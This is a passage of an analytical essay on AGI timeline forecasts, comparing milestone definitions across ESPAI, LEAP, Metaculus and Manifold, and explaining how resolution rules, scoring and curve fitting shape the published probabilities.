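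| LEAP's AGI | 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | No | 90th-percentile professional in 2025 | Five times human labor | A commercial product | One |
| Metaculus's "general AI" | Four tests | One test, the model car | Set by each test; at least some people can pass | None | A system that its developers or others have publicly described | One |
| Metaculus's "weakly general AI" | A few easier tests | No | A typical college-educated person can pass | None | A publicly announced system | One |
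| Automated coder | Software engineering at an AI company | No | Worth more to the company than all its human software engineers | None stated, though cost would affect the choice | AI that the company already uses | Many allowed |

No single ranking of the milestones from easy to hard would be right, so the table doesn't give one. LEAP's AGI has a looser cost limit than HLMI and leaves out physical work, which makes it easier to reach, but it also requires a product that people can buy, which makes it harder. AI could reach both of Metaculus's milestones without being able to do anybody's job, since the only tests that last longer than an afternoon or so are the Atari game and perhaps the model car.

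### When one milestone implies another

Suppose that milestone A can't happen unless milestone B has already happened. Then every possible future in which A arrives by year t is also one in which B has arrived by year t, so

P(A by t) ≤ P(B by t)

for every year. A's timeline curve can touch B's but never rise above it, and A's median can't be earlier than B's. A forecaster who gives A a 40% chance by 2035 has to give B at least 40% by 2035, whatever they think about AI.

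This would be a powerful check on published forecasts if many of their milestones implied each other. Very few do.

| If this has happened | must this have happened? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | FAOL | Yes, if jobs are made up of tasks |
| FAOL | HLMI | Not quite. A machine could do a job better overall but be worse at one task in it |
| HLMI | LEAP's AGI | No. The machines could be separate systems that nobody sells |
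| HLMI | General AI | No. The machines could be separate, and the Turing test may not count as a task |
| General AI | Weakly general AI | Almost. It might not have learned the Atari game, or might have seen too many SAT exams |
| General AI | LEAP's AGI | No. Its tests don't cover whole occupations, and it can cost any amount |
| LEAP's AGI | General AI | No. It doesn't need to control a robot |
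| LEAP's AGI | Automated coder | Almost. The last 10% of programming tasks might be essential |
| HLMI | Automated coder | Almost. AI companies might not yet have built what is feasible |
| Automated coder | Any of the others | No. It covers one occupation |

Metaculus's "general AI" must pass a Turing test. HLMI excludes tasks in which being human is an advantage in itself, and convincing a judge that you are human is arguably the clearest example. Machines could therefore do all the work in an economy better and more cheaply than people and still not meet Metaculus's definition, if judges had become good at spotting them.

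HLMI also may not imply FAOL. Grace and colleagues call the relationship between tasks and occupations "debatable" in their preprint. A job arguably includes responsibilities that don't appear on any list of its tasks. That reading would allow some gap between the two dates, though hardly the seven decades that respondents gave.

"Almost" can still be useful, because the rule has a version for imperfect implications:

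P(A by t) ≤ P(B by t) + P(A by t, but not B by t).

If someone gives general AI a 45% chance of arriving by 2030, and a 5% chance of arriving by then without any system having met the weaker criteria, they have to give weakly general AI at least a 40% chance by the same date. The Metaculus forecasts from October 2026 pass this check easily, because the dates by which weakly general AI had a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of arriving were all earlier than the corresponding dates for general AI.

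LEAP's forecasts imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, half of the 80% chance they give for AGI before 2100. ESPAI's respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047. These forecasts would contradict each other if HLMI implied LEAP's AGI. Someone could accept both by supposing that companies might be able to build such machines for years before selling one that does everything. That seems unlikely to me because companies are racing for customers, and a difference between the two groups of forecasters seems a more natural explanation.

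### Measuring the distance between two milestones

When neither milestone implies the other, or when one does but the size of the gap matters, the quantity to estimate is the definition offset, the time the same forecaster would put between the two milestones. One way to measure it is to ask the same people about both.

Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute report a case of this from a 2022 forecasting tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. A survey after the tournament asked participants for the chance of AGI by 2070, defining AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor, or an equally profound transformation. It also asked for the chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, defined as world economic output in some year exceeding the previous record by more than 15%. A further question, which didn't use that term, asked whether output would ever grow that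 fast by 2100. The median answers were as follows.

| Group | AGI by 2070 | "Transformative AI" by 2070 | Growth above 15% by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78 superforecasters | 13% | 3.8% | 3% |
| 58 or 59 experts | 25% | 16% | 10% |
| 23 domain experts | 20% | 15% | 5% |

The superforecasters thought AGI was more than three times as likely as transformative AI, while the domain experts thought it was only 1.3 times as likely. No single offset between these milestones would suit everybody, because people who think AGI would quickly transform the economy put the two much closer together than people who expect bottlenecks.

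The last two columns describe the same event, and the last one allows thirty more years for it to happen, so its probability should be at least as high, but the median is lower in all three groups. If every participant had answered coherently, the medians would be in the right order, so some participants must have given a lower probability for the longer period. Perhaps the name "transformative AI" made them think about AI, while the question about growth made them think about economic history, in which growth of 15% has never happened. Asking the same people about two milestones measures the difference between the definitions only if they base their forecasts on those definitions.

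One of the tournament's questions was close to Metaculus's "general AI", but with the Atari game in place of the robot. Hadshar gives the superforecasters' median as 2060 on 31 October 2022, when Metaculus's median for the version with the robot was 2040. Most people would expect the milestone to come earlier without the robot, so the difference in definitions can't explain the superforecasters' later date. Correcting for it would widen the twenty-year gap.

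Offsets are easiest to use when they stay constant over time, and those in the AI Futures Project's forecasts roughly have, at least over one quarter. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks also moved about a year and a half earlier, so the gap between the milestones barely changed.

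On Metaculus, the gap between the forecasts for weakly general AI and general AI narrowed a lot in a year. In late October 2025, the page for Anthony's question showed medians of October 2027 and June 2033, five years and eight months apart. A year later, the medians were three years and two months apart. Anyone who used the 2025 gap to convert one forecast into the other in 2026 would have been wrong by two and a half years.

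The other way to measure an offset is to ask about the gap directly. In the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues asked how likely AI was to be vastly better than humans in all professions within two years of HLMI and within 30 years. The median answers were 10% and 60%. A straight line between those points reaches 50% after about 24 years. Asking directly avoids subtracting one uncertain date from another. It also lets respondents who have no idea when HLMI will arrive give a firm opinion about what would follow.

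### Adding a gap to a date

Metaculus also has a direct question about the number of months between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. Its users' median in October 2026 was 28.1 months, far shorter than the ESPAI respondents' gap, even though weak AGI is a much lower milestone than the one where that gap starts. Metaculus has defined superintelligence as AI that can do any task people could do in 2021 at least as well as the best of them, either by itself or by designing other systems to do it. The tasks include professional sports, so the definition covers physical abilities.

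Adding 28.1 months to the median date for weakly general AI, 3 September 2027, gives January 2030 for AI that can outplay professional footballers. The median date for "general AI", which must be able to assemble a model Ferrari, was 8 November 2030. Taken at face value, these forecasts put the football milestone ten months before the assembly milestone.

Adding the medians isn't strictly valid, because the median of a sum is usually not the sum of the medians. Suppose the wait for one event is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 5 years, and the gap before the next is equally likely to be 0.5, 2 or 10 years. The medians are 1 and 2, which add up to 3. But if the wait and the gap are independent, the nine equally likely totals are 0.5, 1.5, 2, 3, 5.5, 7, 10, 11 and 15, and their median is 5.5. The median total is higher than 3 because the wait and the gap can each be much further above their medians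 than below them.

Metaculus's forecast of the gap after weak AGI has a very long tail. In July 2025, *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be...* (2021) showed a median of 29.9 months, but a 25% chance of more than ten years and a 12.1% chance of more than fifty years. Its October 2026 figures are similarly skewed.

| | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | September 2026 | September 2027 | November 2029 |
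| Gap to superintelligence | 8.45 months | 28.1 months | 117 months |
| The two added together | June 2027 | January 2030 | August 2039 |
| General AI | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 |

If the date of weakly general AI is unrelated to the length of the gap between it and superintelligence, the median for superintelligence is roughly early 2032, over a year after the median for general AI. If the two are perfectly linked, so that later dates always go with longer gaps, the medians add exactly and give January 2030. Some link seems likely, since people who expect slow progress before weakly general AI probably expect slow progress after it. The median for superintelligence is therefore probably between January 2030 and early 2032, a range that includes the median for general AI.

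So the forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, but they fit together badly. Superintelligence is a vastly harder milestone than general AI, yet even the most favorable of these calculations puts it only about fifteen months later. Someone who expects AI to improve itself extremely fast could accept that gap, but it would be an odd view for the whole community, which also puts more than three years between the medians for weakly general and general AI. The mismatch was worse in October 2025, when the same addition gave July 2030 for superintelligence, almost three years before the median for general AI. Moving that date two years later would still have put superintelligence first.

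One likely cause is that different people answered the two questions. By October 2026, about 1,900 users had answered the question about general AI, but only 357 had answered the one about the gap, and people who seek out a question about superintelligence may tend to expect it soon. The gap question had also gained only 25 forecasters in a year, so many of its answers could be old.

Another possible explanation is that forecasters have different starting points in mind. The question's title includes "(weak) AGI", and someone who overlooks "weak" will picture something much more capable than a program that can do school mathematics and play an Atari game. If forecasters were thinking of general AI, the 28.1 months should start in November 2030, which would put superintelligence in March 2033. Metaculus could distinguish between these explanations by publishing the medians only for users who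 answered all three questions. If the mismatch remained, the forecasters' reading of the milestones would be the more likely cause.

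## How resolution rules change a forecast

Two people who agree on a definition of AGI and on when it will probably arrive can still have good reason to give different forecasts if different judges will resolve their questions. A platform scores a forecast against its own ruling, so a forecaster who wants a good score should give the probability that the question resolves yes. This can differ from the probability of the event, because the judges might miss the event or rule that it has happened when it hasn't.

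The two probabilities are related by

r = p·s + (1 − p)·f,

where r is the probability that the question resolves yes and p is the forecaster's belief that the milestone will happen by the deadline. The chance that the judges recognize the milestone if it happens is s, and f is the chance of a false yes if it doesn't.

Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance, expects the judges to recognize it 80% of the time, and allows a 5% chance of a false yes. Then r is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.05, which is 50%. A reader who knows r and can estimate s and f can work back to the belief:

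p = (r − f) / (s − f).

In this example, 0.45 divided by 0.75 gives 60% again. The inversion works only if s is larger than f and r lies between them. If someone forecasts 15% and the reader has assumed that f is 20%, that assumption doesn't match what the forecaster had in mind.

False yeses matter most for unlikely events. If a milestone has a 2% chance of happening, the judges are sure to recognize it when it does, and f, the chance that they wrongly rule yes when it doesn't, is only 3%, then r, the overall chance of a yes ruling, is 4.9%. More than half of that comes from mistaken rulings.

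### Forecasting a vote on "rapid progress"

In the first wave of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute gave its expert panel three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all such jobs of up to five days. In the rapid one, no human freelance programmer can outperform AI, which also writes prize-quality novels and cuts years of research to months or less. The panelists forecast what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match. The Institute plans to settle the question in December 2030 by surveying the panel, or a similar one if the panel no longer exists.

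In November 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues) initially reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the world most closely mirroring the rapid scenario. A footnote instead described the answers as forecasts of the probability that LEAP panelists would choose each scenario. Yarrow Bouchard, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed that neither description matched the question. The pseudonymous writer titotal took up the criticism and published an analysis of it.

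The report had mixed up three quantities: the probability that progress will be rapid, the probability that "rapid" will be the panel's most common answer, and the percentage of the panel that will choose "rapid". To show how much the first two can differ, titotal imagines an expert who thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. This expert thinks "rapid" has a 90% chance of being the most common answer if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance if it isn't. The probability that "rapid" will be the most common answer is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%.

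The same calculation can start from the published number, 23%. If that had been a forecast of the panel's verdict, the belief behind it would depend heavily on s and f.

| s | f | Forecast from someone whose belief is 23% | Belief behind a forecast of 23% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% | 23% |
| 90% | 0% | 21% | 26% |
| 80% | 10% | 26% | 19% |
| 90% | 10% | 28% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 36% | 4% |

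With titotal's values for s and f, a forecast is higher than the forecaster's actual belief when that belief is below two-thirds, and lower when it is above two-thirds. An unreliable panel moves forecasts away from 0% and 100%, so forecasters look less certain than they are.

The panelists were forecasting a percentage of people. The formula still works if s and f become the shares of the panel expected to choose "rapid" in each case, but it then gives an expected share of the panel rather than a probability. For example, a panelist who is certain that progress will be rapid and that 60% of the panel will say so should answer LEAP's question with 60%, even though they are also certain that "rapid" will be the most common answer.

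Even a panelist who reads the question correctly needs to know the scoring rule. According to titotal, LEAP scores this question by squared error, which rewards people for giving the average of the shares they think possible, weighted by probability. Someone who puts a 23% chance on a share of 90% and a 77% chance on a share of 20% should answer 36%. Under a rule based on absolute error, the same person should give the median, which is 20%.

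It seems unlikely that many panelists did this. The question takes up three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each full survey. One respondent, the superforecaster David Mathers, later said he had misread the question. Nobody knows how many others gave their own probability of rapid progress, so no single correction to the 23% would be right. If nearly everyone did, the original description may have been roughly true by accident.

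The Institute changed the wording after talking to titotal. The report now says that the average expert expects 23% of LEAP panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, one of its authors, defended the question itself. People may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so researchers couldn't score the experts' answers to a plain question about progress. LEAP exists partly to find out who forecasts well. Karger gave the example of Bob, who would call any outcome "rapid". Bob's own opinion is useless, but his forecast of the other experts' answers could be informative, and researchers can reward him for getting it right.

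titotal accepts the case for having some scoreable questions but doesn't think one answer can separate Bob's view from his view of the panel. Somebody who answers 50% might expect a reliable panel and be torn about AI. Somebody else might think that the panelists will vote at random. For this second person, s and f are both 50%, so r is 50% whatever p is, and the inversion fails because it would mean dividing by zero.

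As a remedy, titotal proposes asking each expert for their own probabilities, then for the probability that each scenario wins the vote, and then for the share of the panel that would agree if a given scenario came true. The Institute could score the forecasts of the vote, and readers would see the expert's own beliefs directly. This seems clearly better if panelists have the patience for it. LEAP already includes some unscored questions, such as one about AI's impact on society by 2040. The Institute told panelists that this question would never resolve because it is subjective.

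Karger also said the problem does not greatly affect the report's results, since each of its five main findings rests on several pieces of evidence, and titotal concedes this. But only a handful of the 18 questions are about AI progress in general, so anyone collecting timeline forecasts is especially likely to pick out the 23%.

### A slow scenario that some people found fast

Bouchard had a separate complaint, which the new wording doesn't address. The slow scenario was the least progress a panelist could choose, but Bouchard thought even that was very ambitious, giving it less than a 0.1% chance of happening by the end of 2030. The scenario includes household robots that can make coffee and unload a dishwasher in some homes, with occasional human help. In a comment on titotal's post, Bouchard noted that Metaculus's users didn't expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032,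 and that an optimistic analyst at Morgan Stanley expected one in about 2035. Presenting so much progress as "slow" might have led panelists to raise their forecasts.

Connacher Murphy replied that panelists were choosing the best match, so the slow scenario also covers futures with less progress than it describes. Murphy added that the question wasn't designed to measure extreme possibilities, and that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario in 2025. The original report described slow progress as a plateau near current levels, which leans toward that view.

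The reply deals with the logical problem, since every future has a best match, but the set of scenarios could still affect people's answers. One test would be to give some panelists a fourth scenario with hardly any progress and see whether the forecasts for "rapid" fell. The disagreement about 2025 also makes the 2030 vote less predictable. If experts can't agree on whether AI has already reached a scenario, some will probably choose different scenarios in 2030 even if they agree on what AI can do.

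### One Atari game

A panel has to reach some verdict when it votes, but a question that depends on a list of tests can stay open because nobody has run one of them. For Metaculus's "weakly general AI" question, the test in doubt is the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the system has to explore all 24 rooms using only the screen and the normal controls.

Specialized programs mastered Montezuma's Revenge years ago. DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human score in 2020, although it used far more play than the 100 hours that Metaculus allows. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a blog post about an OpenAI agent that uses a computer, describes the Metaculus question as seemingly "resolved in spirit" and open only because of the Atari criterion. One trader in the Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* gave the game and the "unified system" rule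 as the reasons for betting no.

At first, the criterion doesn't seem to have kept the forecast date far off, because forecasters kept expecting somebody to meet it soon. When that Manifold market opened, Metaculus's median was 18 October 2025. By December 2024, the median for Metaculus's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* was 11 December 2026, and ten months later the page for Anthony's question showed 17 October 2027. Both medians were about two years away at the time. In October 2026, the median was 3 September 2027. AI improved a great deal between December 2024 and October 2026, but the median date ended up about nine months later.

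One explanation is that forecasters had been too optimistic about AI's abilities. Another is that they gradually realized how long the formalities might take. If a forecaster thinks AI can already do everything on the list, p is 100% and r equals s. The forecaster's date is then a guess about when someone will run the tests and publish the results, and better models would change it only by making someone more likely to do so.

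The question was still open on 26 October 2026, and no developer appears to have published a run that meets the Atari criterion under its conditions. There is indirect evidence that a current model could meet it. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra performed on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system has to explore unfamiliar environments and work out their goals without written instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that kept its reasoning between steps. Learning an Atari game is a slightly different task, but it no longer looks like an obvious gap in what AI can do.

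Participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament had foreseen this problem with a similar list of four tests. According to Hadshar, one team noted that probably nobody would try to build a system with exactly those four abilities. A more capable system might have them all as a by-product, but proving that it could play *Montezuma's Revenge* "might not be top priority". Another team worried that researchers would choose a different game. Forecasters also pointed out that AGI might change the world so radically, perhaps by causing human extinction, that nobody could run the tests.

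A smaller case appears in *hurtling through 2026*, in which a forecaster scored their own predictions in August 2026. One was that AI would make a good original game from a one-paragraph prompt. The forecaster thought that existing models could probably do this with the right software around them, but that the AI-made games on sale didn't demonstrate it because they had needed more human guidance than the prediction allowed.

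Metaculus's limit on SAT exams in training data may take longer to satisfy than its Atari game requirement. Developers train large models on huge amounts of internet text, which presumably includes many more exams than the rules allow, and they have no commercial reason to filter the exams out. This criterion could get harder to satisfy as developers train on more data.

In August 2025, Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) had a median forecast of 28 February 2026, from only 61 people. It allowed less than 30 minutes for learning the game, compared with 100 hours in the question on weakly general AI. Despite this stricter limit, its median was more than a year and a half earlier than the October 2025 median for weakly general AI. This suggests that the later date for weakly general AI had less to do with learning the game than with having one system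 meet every requirement, or with getting somebody to demonstrate it.

### Markets without their creator

On Manifold, the person who creates a market normally decides how it resolves. A user called RemNi created a long series of markets on whether AGI would arrive before each year up to 2048. One of them, *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, had 341 traders. RemNi described AGI as able, in theory, to do any intellectual task a person can, including learning quickly and from experience. The market would resolve yes only if someone created such a system and announced it publicly before the deadline. RemNi later deleted the account, so nobody could clarify how quickly the system had to learn.

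A moderator called dreev suggested copying the rules of a more prominent Manifold market, which relied on a long Turing test with expert judges. Some traders thought the test useless because many humans would fail it, and one argued that AI companies train their models not to deceive people, so the test would give a yes a year or two late. Another option was a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that can take over a job done from home. One trader thought this too weak, because an AI might do the job without being able to learn from experience, while another thought such a worker would probably need that ability. Traders also objected to canceling the markets, which would take back profits years after people had earned them.

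The moderator, Dreev, was betting heavily against AGI in these markets and disclosed this conflict of interest. Dreev expected the remote-worker definition to be harder to satisfy than the Turing test, and so leaned toward the Turing test, partly to avoid accusations of bias.

While a dispute like this continues, the forecast is an average of the probabilities under each possible definition, weighted by how likely the moderators are to choose it. Suppose a trader gives AI a 60% chance of passing the Turing test by the deadline and a 40% chance of becoming a drop-in remote worker. If the moderators seem equally likely to choose either definition, the trader should forecast 50%. That isn't the trader's estimate for either milestone, and the forecast would move to 60% or 40% once the moderators decided, even without any news about AI.

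Rules that rely on announcements can also produce a false yes. AGI Society describes how, in September 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said of Astra, "I do think we're there". Neither gave a definition or a test. Manifold's copy of Metaculus's "general AI" question accepts a confident and credible statement from a system's developers only if they say the system meets the listed criteria, which neither man did. RemNi's wording is looser and leaves traders much more room for dispute.

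Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* estimates how likely a yes is to be false. It resolves when the "general AI" question does, according to whether the market's creator would feel comfortable calling the winning system AGI. Traders gave a 76% chance that the creator wouldn't. That is the chance that there is no AGI given a yes, so it is different from f, the chance of a yes given no AGI. If the Metaculus forecast gives a 50% chance of a yes by November 2030, only 24% of that, or 12 percentage points, would involve a system that the creator accepts as AGI. Seven people trading play money are very weak evidence for the 76%, but the calculation would be the same with a better estimate.

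### Waiting for Nick Bostrom

For one question in the 2022 tournament, participants forecast when Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI exists, so the resolution depended on his judgment alone. Hadshar gives the median forecasts.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 to 32 superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| 12 to 15 experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |

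A straight line between the superforecasters' forecasts for the last two dates reaches 50% in about 2077. Their median for a system that passes the four tests, including the Atari game, was 2060. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, these answers, taken at face value, imply that superforecasters see the four tests as easier to meet. But they may also have expected Bostrom to be slow to agree. One team listed convincing Bostrom among the possible obstacles, along with slow scientific progress and a global catastrophe. Bostrom was born in 1973, so forecasters also had to consider who, if anyone, would decide in his place by 2100.

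A different comparison suggests that Bostrom would be a lenient judge. In the unscored survey after the tournament, the superforecasters' median was 13% for AGI by 2070, while the straight line for the Bostrom question gives about 42% by the same year. If the resolution rule alone explained this gap, there would have to be at least a one-in-three chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI when nothing met the survey's definition. His bar might well be lower than the survey's, which was roughly the full replacement of human labor. But 78 superforecasters answered the survey, without working in teams, and only about 30 answered the Bostrom question, so these forecasts can't show whether he is a strict judge or a lenient one.

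### Late rulings and fixed deadlines

The effect of recognizing a milestone late depends on the question. Metaculus's question about weakly general AI doesn't close until 2200, so if somebody runs the Atari test three years late, the question still resolves to a date, just three years too late. On a yes-or-no question with a fixed deadline, the same delay can change the answer from yes to no.

The value of s therefore depends on the deadline. Maya, the invented forecaster, gives her milestone a 10% chance by 2030, 30% by 2035 and 50% by 2040. If she expects the judges to take five years to recognize it, she should give a question with a 2035 deadline only a 10% chance of resolving yes, so s is 10% divided by 30%, or one-third. For a 2040 deadline it is 30% divided by 50%, or 60%, and for 2050 it is nearly 90%. Anyone who estimates s from a distant deadline and applies it to a near one will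 badly underestimate the chance Maya gives the milestone of arriving by the near deadline.

Official bodies can cause this kind of delay. LEAP's panelists forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. Under the rules Murphy and colleagues describe, the question resolves no without a credible report from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, even if mathematicians have accepted the proof. If people produced the solution with AI's help, a yes also requires three of five specialist mathematicians to agree that AI's part was original, important and probably indispensable. In 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The 2030 forecast probably leaves out more solutions still waiting for a report than the 2040 forecast does.

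### What to record before using a number

The first thing to save is the exact question as forecasters saw it, along with the scoring rule. A summary isn't enough, since even LEAP's own summary of its question was incorrect. It also helps to record who decides the outcome, what has to be public, whether anyone has a reason to run the necessary test, and what happens if the judge is no longer available.

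| Question | Who decides | What a yes needs besides the ability | Deadline | Likely effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP's "rapid progress" | The LEAP panel, by vote | None; the result is a share of votes | December 2030 | Pulled away from 0% and 100% |
| LEAP's Millennium Prize question | The Clay Institute, and sometimes five mathematicians | An official report | End of 2027, 2030 and 2040 | Lower, especially for near deadlines |
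| Metaculus's "weakly general AI" | Metaculus | A public Atari run by a system that has seen few SAT exams | 2200 | Later |
| RemNi's markets | Manifold's moderators | A public announcement and a choice of definition | The end of each year | Either direction |
| The Bostrom question | Nick Bostrom | His agreement | 2030, 2050 and 2100 | Either direction |

The last step is to record ranges for s and f, with reasons. If the reasons are good, the inversion gives a range for the forecaster's belief. If they are mostly guesses, it is better to keep the original number and label it as a forecast of the ruling.

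## Putting different dates and answer formats on one curve

Differences in definitions and resolution rules aside, a published forecast is usually only a point or two on a timeline curve, and different sources rarely publish the same points. Each respondent to the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) gave three points. The Forecasting Research Institute also gives three for the experts on its LEAP panel, but they are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. Kokotajlo and colleagues announced a single median. To compare these forecasts at the same year, readers have to fill in the rest of each curve, which adds assumptions that no forecaster stated.

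### Fitting a curve to three answers

In both of ESPAI's answer formats, each answer pairs a number of years with a probability. Someone who expects a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50 has given the points (5, 10%), (20, 50%) and (50, 90%). Those were the median answers in the 2023 round.

Since the 2016 round, Grace and colleagues have fitted a gamma distribution to each person's points. This is a smooth curve that starts at 0% and climbs towards 100%:

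F(t) = (1 / (Γ(k) θᵏ)) × ∫₀ᵗ xᵏ⁻¹ e^(−x/θ) dx

Here t is the number of years since the survey. The shape k controls how slowly the curve starts, the scale θ stretches it along the time axis, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes it level off at 100%. A computer searches for the k and θ that make the sum of squared errors as small as possible:

(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

For the respondent above, k = 1.5 and θ = 16.9 years fit very well, giving a curve that passes through 10%, 50% and 88% at the three dates. The curve also gives a 69% chance within thirty years, a date the respondent never mentioned. Grace and colleagues fit a curve for every respondent in this way and average the curves.

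Combining the two answer formats requires whole curves, because the formats have no points in common. Comparing rounds in the fixed-years format also requires them, because "within 20 years" meant 2036 in the first round and 2043 in the third. Adamczewski questions whether to fit curves at all, since respondents typed in numbers and never saw the resulting curves. He thinks the raw answers may be better for a single question in a single format.

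He objects to the particular curve. A gamma distribution has two adjustable numbers, so it can match two points exactly but generally not three. When it can't match the third, minimizing squared error often fits two points perfectly and the other terribly. In his examples, the badly fitted point is always the 10% or the 90% answer. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which multiplies the odds by 777.

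Squared error allows this because it counts a miss of ten percentage points the same wherever it occurs. Adamczewski recommends log loss instead, which for each point is

−[p log F(t) + (1 − p) log(1 − F(t))].

The table compares the two measures for misses of about the same size. Log loss isn't zero even for a perfect fit, so the last column shows how far the loss is above its minimum.

| Respondent's answer | Fitted curve | Squared error | Extra log loss |
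|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.010 | 0.02 |
| 90% | 99.98% | 0.010 | 0.53 |

Log loss penalizes the second miss about 26 times as heavily as the first. This makes sense because the respondent left a one-in-ten chance of a longer wait, while the fitted curve leaves a chance of one in several thousand.

Even with a better measure of error, a two-parameter curve can't fit three arbitrary points exactly. Adamczewski therefore also used interpolated curves, which are smooth and match every answer exactly. The interpolation method is proprietary, but he published the fitted curves. He points out that nobody has given a reason to think experts' beliefs follow a gamma distribution, and without one it is hard to justify overriding their answers.

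Adamczewski tried log loss, interpolated curves and several other families of distributions, and none changed the survey's combined forecast much. He doesn't fully understand why, though he notes that most of the individual gamma fits were acceptable. He found extremely poor fits for a little over 15% of the data. Even if 15% of the curves were ten percentage points too high in the same year, the average would be only 1.5 points too high, and in practice the errors fall in different years for different people.

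So the fitting method can't explain why ESPAI's dates differ from those of other sources. The method matters much more when studying one respondent's curve, or when pooling curves by a rule that gives extreme probabilities more influence than a simple average does.

### Answers of "never" and questions that stop

A gamma curve always approaches 100%, so it can't represent a belief that the milestone may never arrive. Grace and colleagues recorded "never" as 100 million years and found that their results didn't depend on the exact number. That makes sense because a gamma curve that fits the respondent's other answers will be very close to 100% long before then.

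Suppose someone gives 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for a 50% chance, and "never" for 90%. The best fit by squared error passes through the first two points but misses the third. It reaches 90% after a little over 50 years and 99% within a century. This is practically the same curve as for the respondent who answered 5, 20 and 50 years, even though the person who answered "never" thinks there is at least a 10% chance that HLMI never comes. An interpolated curve would stay below 90% for 100 million years, which is much closer to what that person meant.

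Few respondents wrote "never", so this hardly affects the aggregate either.

A more natural way to handle "never" is to split the curve into two parts:

F(t) = q × G(t)

where q is the chance that the milestone ever arrives and G is the timeline curve supposing that it does. The invented forecaster Maya, who gives her milestone an 80% chance this century, needs a ceiling of this sort. A survey could ask for q directly, then ask when.

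Fixed-years questions leave a similar gap at the top of the curve because they don't cover later dates. Their median answers for HLMI were 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40. An exponential curve, the simplest kind of gamma distribution, fits these fairly well if it closes half of the remaining distance to 100% every 40 years. It gives 16%, 29% and 50% at those dates and reaches 90% in 2156. But a curve that levels off at 55% would fit the same answers and never reach 90%, so the 2156 date comes from the choice of curve.

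The gamma curves for full automation of labor (FAOL) reach an average of 80% in 2843, according to Adamczewski's summary of the earlier method, but the fixed-years questions stopped at 2073. A chart of these results should probably mark where the experts' answers end, since most readers will assume the whole line came from them.

### Forecasts that assume the milestone arrives

LEAP's question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) already separates q, here the chance of AGI before 2100, from G. The median expert put q at 80%. Multiplying the experts' conditional forecasts by q gives the overall chance.

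| By | 2039 | 2050 | 2065 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance, if AGI arrives before 2100 | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Overall chance | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |

The overall curve passes 50% between 2050 and 2065. Linear interpolation puts the crossing at about 2057. The curve is probably rising more slowly by then than it was before 2050, so I also interpolated on the logarithm of the wait, which gives late 2056. Either way, the ordinary median is about seven years later than the 2050 in the Institute's headline. That makes it about ten years later than ESPAI's 2047 for HLMI, while the headline year is three years later.

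The ordinary median is the year when G reaches 0.5/q, which here is 62.5%. It depends heavily on q, the probability of arrival before 2100. If the panel had put q at 90%, the same conditional dates would imply a median of about 2053. At 60%, the median would be about 2077, and below 50% it would not fall in this century.

LEAP's superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, so their overall chance by 2047 is 40%. The Institute's post gives no 75% date for them, so their ordinary median is a guess. If their curve rises after its midpoint at the same rate as the experts' curve, that median would be around 2054.

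These products are all approximate because the 80% and the dates are medians across the panel, and the panelist who gave the median answer to one question may not have given the median answer to the other. Here are three invented panelists.

| | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 95% | 70% | 66.5% |
| Ben | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Chloe | 40% | 50% | 20% |
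| Median | 80% | 50% | 20% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40%, but the median of the panelists' own overall chances is 20%. The two would be equal if the panelists ranked in the same order on both questions, with those more confident about AGI this century also expecting it sooner. That seems likely to be roughly true of real experts, which is a reason to take 2057 fairly seriously. The Forecasting Research Institute could resolve this by multiplying each panelist's answers before taking medians.

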